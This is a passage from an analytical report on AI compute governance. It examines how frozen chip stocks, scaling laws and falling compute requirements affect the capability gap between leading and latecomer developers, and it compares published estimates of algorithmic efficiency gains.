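With k = 4 and g = 3, the delay grows from 1.2 years at the start to 2.9 years after three years and 4.0 years after five. The stock ratio grows much faster, from 20 to 1,280 in three years. A k of 4 is somewhat below the fivefold yearly growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates for the largest training runs.

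In this race, the delay starts at only 1.2 years because the incumbent's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so it passed the latecomer's present level recently. If a freeze then begins, the latecomer has to make up the same difference in effective compute while growing threefold a year, so the delay rises to 2.7 years and stays there. If the race continues, the delay rises past 2.7 years and keeps growing. Efficiency gains are the same in both cases, so the freeze is what stops the gap in compute from growing. A latecomer that could have expanded as fast as the incumbent would do better without the freeze, because it would stay just 1.2 years behind.

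These calculations keep g constant, but a freeze might slow efficiency gains too. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as the result of experiments, which need chips, and allow for ideas becoming harder to find. They estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year while compute for experiments grew rapidly. In their model, this exponential progress fades if experimental compute stops growing.

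How quickly progress slows depends on how much harder ideas become to find. Suppose that, with constant compute for experiments, efficiency rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor, starting at a pace equivalent to threefold a year. The latecomer would then need about 17 years to make the 20-fold gain that matches the incumbent's starting level, compared with 2.7 years if efficiency kept tripling annually. The stock ratio would still be 20. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research and that researchers' labour does not. If AI systems came to do much of the research, progress might slow less than in this example.

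### The argument that capabilities converge

The gap in what models can do may shrink even when the ratio in compute stays constant or grows. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that "meek" models, those trained on small, fixed budgets, eventually close the capability gap even if the largest developers keep increasing their spending exponentially.

They start with loss, a model's error in predicting the next token, which falls with effective compute C:

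loss = A × C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because people's writing is never fully predictable. The paper takes A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7 from earlier research. With this α, each doubling of compute removes about a tenth of the loss above L₀.

The meek developer spends $1,000 on training each year's model. The frontier developer also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by gᵢ = 3.6 every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (gₕ = 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (gₐ = 2.8 a year). If both start with compute C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

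gap = A × C₀^(−α) × [(gₐgₕ)^(−αt) − (gₐgₕgᵢ)^(−αt)]

The first term in the brackets is for the meek model and the second is for the frontier model. Both terms shrink towards zero, so their difference does too. The gap first widens because the frontier model improves faster, then narrows as the frontier model has less loss left to remove.

With these values, the gap peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years. It falls to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the frontier developer is by then spending roughly $340 million and the meek developer still $1,000. Gundlach and colleagues find that using a much lower α of 0.057, from an older 2020 scaling law, delays the peak to about ten years.

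Gundlach and colleagues convert a gap in loss between two models into the amount of human text an ideal judge would need to see to tell, with 95% confidence, which model predicts it better. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap, so a gap of 0.20 takes about 13 tokens and a gap of 0.09 about 30. The judge would need fewer tokens of specialised text.

People care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so the paper also looks at MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Scores rise along an S-shaped curve as loss falls. As with loss, the frontier model pulls ahead and then the meek model catches up. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the frontier model keeps its lead for longer. The fitted curve levels off at 80% because no model in the data scored higher, although the exam allows higher scores.

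In their test closest to a freeze, Gundlach and colleagues stop the growth of frontier spending after five years. By then the frontier developer is spending about 580 times as much as the meek one, and the ratio stays there. The gap in loss is nearly the same as under continued growth, because extra compute already reduces the frontier model's loss very little.

The argument applies best to models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are less sure it applies to models that learn from their own trial and error or from data other models produce, as R1 did. They also accept that a small difference in loss can matter a lot in a contest, where an opponent looks for situations the other side handles badly.

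### Bounded and unbounded measures

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers and two others, substantially qualifies that paper. It shows that the answer depends on how one measures capability, using the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible in between. Her measure has a maximum of 100%, so over time she will notice less and less difference between a frontier model and a cheap one. The other wants the AI to complete the longest possible task at an acceptable failure rate. His measure has no maximum, so he will keep preferring the frontier model.

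The general result covers any measure that rises smoothly with effective compute, when one developer's compute grows by a factor a each year and another's by a larger factor b. If the measure has an upper limit, the gap between the developers on that measure eventually vanishes. If it has no upper limit and its growth is regular enough, the gap vanishes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

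The double logarithm comes from the assumption of exponential growth. After t years the two developers have bᵗ and aᵗ times their original compute. Taking the logarithm turns these into t log b and t log a, whose ratio is always log b / log a. Taking it again turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference. The gap is therefore constant on a measure equal to log log C, and it persists or widens on any measure that grows faster. Very few measures grow more slowly than log log C without having a limit. Going from 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ FLOP adds only as much to log log C as going from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰.

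The same ability can often be measured on a scale with a maximum or on one without. Fogelson and colleagues show that when a model's error rate on test questions is low, it is roughly proportional to the part of the loss that training can remove, so it falls as a power of compute. With the usual scaling law, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. The score can't exceed 100%, so the gap in scores closes. But reliability counted in "nines" (90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on) rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute and has no maximum. On that measure, a frontier developer that keeps expanding faster keeps widening its lead.

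Fogelson and colleagues conclude from this that controls on a rival's chips can sustain a gap where unbounded performance matters, but only delay the rival where performance has a limit.

### The same measures with frozen stocks

Both papers assume that the frontier's compute keeps growing faster than everyone else's. A freeze rules that out, and neither paper derives the general result for a fixed stock ratio. The rest of this part is therefore derived from their formulas, not taken from their published results.

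On a logarithmic scale of effective compute, an incumbent with 20 times the latecomer's chip stock is ln 20, or about 3.0, ahead. Shared efficiency gains move both along the scale at the same speed, so this distance doesn't change. The capability gap is the amount that measured capability rises over that distance. As both advance, the gap closes if the curve of capability on this scale flattens out, stays constant if the curve is a straight line, and grows if the curve keeps getting steeper.

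| How the measure depends on effective compute C | Example | Gap if the incumbent's compute grows faster | Gap with frozen stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off at a maximum | Test score | Closes in the end | Closes |
| Rises with log log C | None in common use | Stays constant | Closes |
| Rises with log C | "Nines" of reliability | Grows | Stays constant |
| Rises as a power of C | Length of task | Grows | Grows |

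Freezing stocks thus moves the boundary for an unbounded measure from log log C to log C. This helps latecomers, but only on measures that grow more slowly than log C.

On loss, the gap with frozen stocks is

gap = A × C₀^(−α) × (1 − 20^(−α)) × g^(−αt)

where C₀ is now the latecomer's effective compute at the freeze. Unlike the gap in the 2025 paper, this one never widens first. It shrinks by about 16% a year at g = 3 and 30% a year at g = 10.

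The error rate behaves the same way. If 90 times the compute halves the error, a 20-fold advantage in compute leaves the latecomer with about 1.6 times the incumbent's error, however many years pass. At g = 3, if the latecomer starts with a 10% error rate, the incumbent starts with 6.3%. After four years the rates are about 5.1% and 3.2%, and after eight years about 2.6% and 1.6%. The gap falls from 3.7 percentage points to about 1. A user who wants a good answer most of the time will soon find the two models equally useful, but a company that runs millions of unsupervised tasks and pays for every mistake will still pay for 1.6 times as many with the latecomer's model.

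METR measures a model's task length as the time a skilled person needs for the longest task the model completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues argue that this length rises as a power of effective compute. To test this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same training methods. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the trend flattened somewhat at the top. The researchers estimated most of the task lengths from other tests and do not consider the evidence decisive.

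The exponent linking task length to effective compute can be estimated from the trends that Fogelson and colleagues use. Frontier training compute has grown about 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, while METR's task length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. These figures imply an exponent of 0.49, so task length grows roughly with the square root of effective compute. If the incumbent's stock is 20 times the latecomer's, its models could handle tasks 4.3 times as long.

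The table applies this at g = 3 to a latecomer whose models start with a task length of one hour. It also shows how often each side's models would succeed at a one-hour task, based on METR's finding that the tasks models complete half the time are about five times as long as those they complete 80% of the time.

| Years after the freeze | Task length, latecomer | Task length, incumbent | Success at one-hour tasks, latecomer | Success at one-hour tasks, incumbent |
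|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 4.3 hours | 50% | 78% |
| 4 | 8.5 hours | 37 hours | 86% | 96% |
| 8 | 72 hours | 310 hours | 98% | 99% |

For the same models, the gap on one-hour tasks nearly disappears over eight years, while the gap in task length grows from about 3 hours to about 240. The incumbent's tasks remain 4.3 times as long as the latecomer's. A latecomer would see the narrowing gap on one-hour tasks as catching up, but a company that wants an AI system to run a month-long project would see no catching up.

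The exponent is uncertain. Fogelson and colleagues also describe a simple mechanism in which a long task is a series of steps and one error ruins it. Halving the error per step would then double the task length, which would take 90 times the compute, and the incumbent's tasks would be only about 1.6 times as long as the latecomer's. But in the seven months that task length took to double, the effective compute of frontier models grew only about fourfold. Either the mechanism is too simple, or something besides training compute, such as longer reasoning, contributed much of the growth, in which case an exponent of 0.49 overstates the effect of training compute alone. In either case, the gap in hours grows.

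The latecomer also has a twentieth as many chips as the incumbent for running its models. Gundlach and colleagues assume, following earlier research, that inference compute multiplies training compute, so that doubling one makes up for halving the other. An incumbent that uses 20 times as much training compute and 20 times as much inference compute per task would then have a combined advantage of 400, and the delay at g = 3 would be 5.5 years. That is probably too high. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that longer reasoning has sharply diminishing returns, including on METR's tasks, and an incumbent may prefer to use its extra chips to serve more customers.

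### Games and rankings

Both kinds of measure are easy to see in board games, because researchers can train many players with different amounts of compute. Each player receives an Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained programs to play Connect Four and Pentago by playing against themselves, and found that Elo rose with the logarithm of compute. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), earlier work by Jones found the same relationship in Hex, with the same slope on boards of different sizes.

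Elo is a logarithmic scale of a quantity called Bradley-Terry strength. A player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 three times out of four. If Elo rises with the logarithm of compute, strength rises as a power of compute. If chip stocks are frozen, the incumbent's strength then stays a fixed multiple of the latecomer's, so its win rate never changes. An incumbent with 20 times the compute would win about 95% of games if strength were proportional to compute, and about 82% if strength grew with the square root of compute. Without a freeze, an incumbent whose compute kept growing faster than the latecomer's would eventually win almost every game.

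Chess against people looks quite different. A computer's victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov was once a surprise, and Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion. The best chess programs are still much stronger than the phone's, but a person would lose to either. Shared efficiency gains will eventually let a latecomer outplay humans, but they do not help it outplay the incumbent.

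Some rewards depend only on rank. A government might award a contract to whichever model does best on a test, even if it leads by only a tenth of a point. Pilz and colleagues mention automated trading, where a slightly faster trader can capture most of the profit, and lawsuits, where each side has to beat the other's argument. The incumbent can therefore keep winning after the gap in scores has almost closed. Chance reduces this advantage slightly, since a test with few questions will sometimes rank the weaker model first.

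Military and economic rivalry between states probably includes many contests of this kind, so a latecomer worried about its rival's AI would be little reassured if the two sides' exam scores converged.

### Evidence from rankings of real models

The observed gaps between models have mostly narrowed, even though chip stocks are not frozen and the largest training runs keep growing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies LM Arena, a website that ranks models with Elo-style ratings based on which of two answers people prefer. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53%, the gap to the twentieth by 61%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of different developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold, so the narrowing isn't explained by leading companies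 sometimes filling several places with their own models.

Raman and colleagues also found that when a developer released a new model, it gained about 4.8 more points in a category, such as mathematics or creative writing, for every 10 points further behind the leader it had been there. The pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. Measurement error could explain some of this, since a model whose rating was too low by chance tends to be followed by one with a more accurate rating, but they found that it didn't explain all of it.

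These results are hard to reconcile with a simple extension of the board-game findings. If Arena ratings rose with the logarithm of compute and all developers got the same efficiency gains, leaders whose compute grew faster should have pulled away. Arena ratings may flatten out once most answers are good enough for the people who vote. The paper's proof that gaps close is consistent with this, because it assumes that extra investment eventually adds almost nothing to any capability. Alternatively, the lower-ranked developers may have increased their compute as quickly as the leaders, or gained more from new methods, including by training on the leaders' outputs. Raman and colleagues did not measure compute, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

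Gundlach and colleagues found a similar split in older data. They compared the best model available at any price with the best that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and the gap on a harder version of MMLU shrank remarkably. When they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap stayed constant or grew. The size comparison is closer to the latecomer's situation, because cheap models can improve for reasons other than their developers' training methods, such as distillation from larger models. However, the size comparison covers only models with published parameter counts, and Gundlach and colleagues consider it inconclusive.

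## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The delays calculated above assume that methods become three or ten times as efficient each year. The published estimates Barnett collected range from threefold to 60-fold a year. Argument B requires only that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, which nearly all the estimates support, but the speed of the fall determines how long a cap would keep a capability from most holders. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A developer could match that model with 10²³ FLOP after a little over six years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or after about 20 months if it falls 60-fold. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, 250 chips could perform 10²³ FLOP in about 12 days.

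### Catching up and moving the frontier

Researchers can work out the catch-up rate from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute alone, because it concerns capabilities that some developer has already reached. Efficiency gains at the frontier are harder to measure, because measuring them means comparing what today's methods achieve at the largest scale with what older methods would have achieved at that scale. Nobody trains a 2020 design with 2026 amounts of compute, so researchers usually train the older design at several smaller sizes and extrapolate.

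Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft agreement described at the start, gives reasons why catching up may be faster in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Followers know that the capability is possible and may know how the leader achieved it. They can also use the leader's model to produce training data for smaller ones. And the first model to reach a level sometimes wastes compute. xAI's Grok 3 was the first in Scher's data to reach one score, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, though methods had not become ten times as efficient in that week.

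Efficiency gains at the frontier could still be large. If adding compute improves capability only slightly at the largest scales, even a modest improvement in methods has the same effect as a large increase in compute.

Argument B depends on the catch-up rate if someone has already reached the dangerous capability, and on the frontier rate if nobody has. Researchers have measured catch-up only during a race in which leaders kept releasing stronger models for others to learn from, so a cap that slowed the leaders would probably slow the followers too.

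### Statistical models of compute, capability and time

One way to estimate efficiency gains is to fit a formula to data on many models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and the loss each reached on standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. They started from a scaling law in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D increase. They then assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra data, growing by a constant factor each year:

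loss = A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

Here t is the time since a reference year, and the researchers estimate the growth rates n and d along with the other constants. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so better methods make effective compute grow at the rate n + d.

With this formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training, not reasoning training or other later improvements.

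Developers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI's newsletter on software progress, whose author worked on the study, concedes that this is false and reports a criticism by Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The newsletter also gives a wider confidence interval, 1.5 to 64, calculated from updated data. Extending the estimated trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain, but no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

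Loss on Wikipedia articles says little about whether a recent model can write software, and most tests of such skills soon become too easy to track progress for long. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. Models that had taken several tests then link easy tests to hard ones. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, related capability to training compute:

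capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k is the capability gained when compute rises by a factor of e, about 2.7, and b is the quality of the methods. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the four sizes within each generation share a training recipe, and found an average of 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

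This result is very sensitive to k. Estimates from the Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while those from the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and a factor of 20. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed progress. Across all three generations and their confidence intervals, the factor ranges from 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues (2025) followed the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9. The main estimate leaves out distilled models. Including them lowered it only slightly, to 5, so distillation does not seem to explain the fast rates by itself, although developers often don't disclose which models they distilled.

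### Lines through the cheapest models

The other way is to observe the fall more directly, as MIRI's analysis does for models released between 2023 and 2025. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute with their scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index was then an average of ten tests. Scher chose score thresholds (5, 10, 15 and so on) and, for each, listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that had reached it. He plotted their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The slope of the best-fitting line is the catch-up rate at that threshold.

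The rates range from about 2× a year at one threshold to 30,000× at another, with a median of 16×. An average weighted toward the thresholds Scher trusted most is 57×, which he rounds to 60×. Taking other research into account as well, he estimated the actual rate at about 20× a year for the recent past and the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and did better on the tests. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, or a rate of about 47-fold per year.

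This approach needs no formula for how compute produces capability, but it is more sensitive to errors in the data. Only the models that used the least compute count, so a model whose compute is underestimated can set the line. Scher at first got rates of around 200, partly because of mistaken compute figures for two small models. Some lines also rest on only two or three models. In an extreme case from Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Extending that over a year gives a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

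Ho and colleagues (2025) had tried the same approach on their own capability scale. They got a median of 10, with individual results from 2 to 400, and considered the approach too unreliable for their main estimate. Scher found this reasoning unconvincing, because their main estimate rests on only 12 Llama models.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, disputed Scher's method in an online discussion. He first objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, produced most of the result. Many people think their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Shah wanted separate estimates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. Shah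 accepted that the two models had not produced most of the result, but pointed out that removing two data points had changed the average a lot.

He also objected to the implausible slopes. Scher's rates ran from 1.15 a year to a number with 17 digits, depending on the threshold and on which models the data included. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular figure from such a method. But most of the results were above 3 a year, his previous estimate, so he thought it was right to raise it.

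Another objection is that newer models may look more capable than they are, because developers increasingly tune them to well-known tests and test questions leak into training data. Scher accepted this. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before they answer, which uses more compute on each run. The newer of the two Qwen models wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index and the older one about 8.5 million, so the extra compute in use offset part of the saving in training. Scher replied that reasoning is itself an improvement in methods and that running a model usually costs little compared with what a malicious actor could spend. He cited a study in which AI systems produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah thought that running costs matter for today's economically useful tasks. The extra compute would also matter more under a holdings cap, which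 limits the chips available for running models as well as for training them.

By the end they were not far apart. Shah agreed that a factor of 3 is too low for the catch-up rate.

| Estimate | Models and method | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023, pre-training only, statistical model of loss | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Statistical model of scores on 38 tests | 6× | 1–50× |
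| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct method | Models of similar capability compared over time | 10× | 2–400× |
| MIRI, overall view | 2023–2025, lines through the cheapest models, plus judgement | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | Best guess from all of these, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

Some of the ranges are confidence intervals, some are personal judgements, and one is the spread of individual results. The estimates also share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A simpler comparison in the newsletter avoids some of these difficulties. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scored far better on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Based on how scores on this exam rise with compute, the newsletter estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. It concludes that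 "several times per year" is a safer description than any single number, which seems right. The older figure of 3 is probably too low for catching up, mainly because it leaves out post-training, and the figure of 60 relies on a weighting that a few unusual models can shift.

### A forecast for September 2026

Scher and Shah also made a testable forecast of the least training compute a model would need to score 65 on the Intelligence Index one year after the release of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Epoch AI estimates that this experimental model, released on 29 September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher's data gave it a score of 65.9.

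| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13× |

Shah took Scher's data at face value and expected the forecast to overstate what he would count as catch-up progress.

Artificial Analysis then replaced three of the index's tests, which the best models had largely mastered, with harder ones, and the leading model at the time scored only 51 on the new version, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports. A score of 65 on the new version was therefore not comparable to the 65 in the forecast. Later versions changed the scale again. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 52 in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026), but only 45 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek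 V4 Pro 0424 vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B*.

Two websites that copy these scores now list V3.2-Exp at 32.9 (Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*) and 25.4 (LLMBase), without naming the version of the index. The original 65.9 is also doubtful, because LLMBase lists the model's results on ten individual tests, which appear to be those in the index when Scher did his analysis, and they average 57. The 65.9 score may belong to V3.2, the successor that DeepSeek released in December 2025, shortly before Scher published.

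A much smaller model did overtake V3.2-Exp on capability. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 in August 2026, six weeks before the deadline, according to Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. That is far above both rescaled scores for V3.2-Exp. Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters, while V3.2-Exp, which has the same basic design as V3, has 671 billion.

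But the forecast was about training compute, and even a small model can take a lot of compute to train. If Qwen 3.8 27B is dense, as its name suggests, each training token takes about 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP. To stay within Shah's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, Alibaba would have had to train it on fewer than about 1.9 trillion tokens, and it trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. With 18 trillion tokens, Qwen 3.8 27B would have taken about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above both 80% intervals and not much below the training compute of V3.2-Exp.

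That wouldn't refute the forecast either, since Qwen 3.8 27B scored much higher than it needed to and a model trained with less compute might have sufficed. The most likely candidates are mixture-of-experts models with few active parameters. Qwen3.6 35B A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token and scores 19 on version 4.3 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*. This is below both copied scores for V3.2-Exp, though the index versions may differ. The forecast is still unsettled, but someone could settle it on a steadier scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the *Rosetta Stone* method. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists the model at 144 on that index, so the remaining step is to estimate the training compute of every later model that scores at least as high.

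### How much of the gain comes from better data

Epoch AI's newsletter notes that a gain of 10-fold a year would make the methods behind DeepSeek's V3 about a million times as efficient as those behind OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two designs differ in many details, but the differences look too small to explain a gain that large. Part of the explanation may be that some innovations save more compute at larger scales, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues. Another part is better training data.

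Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains come from better training data. He considers the architectures and training set-ups of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 2 practically identical, yet Qwen3 is vastly more capable. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, much of it synthetic (written by other AI models). Leading developers also pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and build practice copies of websites and software for models to learn in. Millidge acknowledges that he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and suggests testing his claim by training old and new designs on old and new data.

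*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

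The data had improved a great deal. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from the whole public web, with a trained filter picking the text most likely to improve a model.

Together, the two improvements gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold, so the savings partly overlap. The yearly gain is also well below the usual figure of 3-fold. To explain the gap, the researchers say that some innovations help only in larger models or with longer texts, and that the result depends on the choice of recipes, data collections and tests. The experiment also left out synthetic data, text written by paid experts and better ways of splitting text into tokens. The researchers also suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which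 have room to learn from poor text as well as good. The factors of 12 and 3.7 may therefore not hold at the frontier.

The statistical estimates can't separate these sources. Ho and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Synthetic data complicates the accounting further, because published figures for a model's training compute usually leave out the compute used for the larger model that generated its data. Some people still count synthetic data as an algorithmic gain, because producing good synthetic data takes better methods.

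The broad definition of algorithmic efficiency used so far includes data, so the fall in compute is still real, but this does change what a latecomer has to obtain. A new optimiser or attention method can be described in a published paper, while a good data set may stay private and cost a great deal to build. Millidge puts the revenues of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, apparently mostly from large AI developers.

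Algorithmic gains that come from better training data are also narrower than those from a better optimiser, which helps with almost everything a model learns. A million worked mathematics problems help mainly with mathematics. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which no test covers. The estimates measure the fall in compute for skills that developers have worked hard to improve, so they may overstate how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls if nobody has built training data for it.

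## Whether developers with few chips get the same gains

The earlier calculations for frozen chip holdings assume that every improvement in methods helps a developer with few chips as much as one with many. But some improvements help only in large training runs. Finding improvements also takes chips, both for experiments and for running the AI systems that now do part of the research. Developers can also keep their discoveries to themselves.

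### Gains that grow with scale

Before 2017, the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. That year Google researchers introduced the Transformer, which uses attention to look back at all the earlier tokens at once. Nearly all language models are now Transformers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which shares several MIT authors with *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, measures how much training compute the switch to Transformers and later changes saved.

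In one experiment, researchers started from a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the model's numbers before each step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A better rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.87× |
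| A better way of encoding each token's position | 1.44× |
| A better activation function in the feed-forward steps | 1.17× |
| A better schedule for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05× |

When the researchers undid four improvements together, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.43 times implied by multiplying the separate results. They suggest that an old part works less well in a modern model than it did with other parts from its own time.

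Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The smaller improvements saved about the same proportion at every size tested, so the gain from moving to Transformers was scale-dependent, while the other gains apparently were not.

In the fitted curves, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. A Transformer trained with C FLOP therefore matches an LSTM trained with compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. If both developers train Transformers, an incumbent's 20-fold compute advantage over a latecomer is equivalent to about a 64-fold (20^1.39) advantage in LSTM compute. Using only the two measured savings, 6.3 and 26, gives about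 70.

When both developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the incumbent still has 20 times the latecomer's compute, but the gap in their removable loss grows. On the fitted slopes, the latecomer has 1.22 times the incumbent's removable loss if both train LSTMs, and 1.32 times if both train Transformers. Another invention that made removable loss fall more steeply with compute would widen the gap again, even if everyone adopted it on the same day.

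The MIT group also extrapolated to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they took as the frontier in 2025. At that scale, the total saving since the LSTM is 21,400-fold. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 846, and a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and training data accounts for a factor of nearly 10. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed putting most additional compute into larger models, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that training data should grow just as fast as model size. The two rules do about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the newer one does better in larger runs. The other improvements the group counted combine to a factor of less than 3.

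Epoch AI's newsletter criticises this extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the Transformer runs at about 10¹⁸, so the group had to extend its curves across five orders of magnitude, and the slopes may change over that range. The newsletter also points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

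The MIT group's sensitivity analysis starts from a total of 3,360-fold for 2023, while the main text has 6,930-fold. If the difference between the two slopes were up to a quarter smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The experiments are good evidence that Transformers gain on LSTMs as compute grows, at least at small scale, but the estimated size of the gain at the frontier is close to a guess.

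Scale-dependent gains also make yearly rates of progress misleading. Suppose a developer keeps the same Transformer design and trains ever larger versions of it. Its methods would seem to become 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but would not improve when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A latecomer whose chip stock cannot grow would not get this 63% yearly gain.

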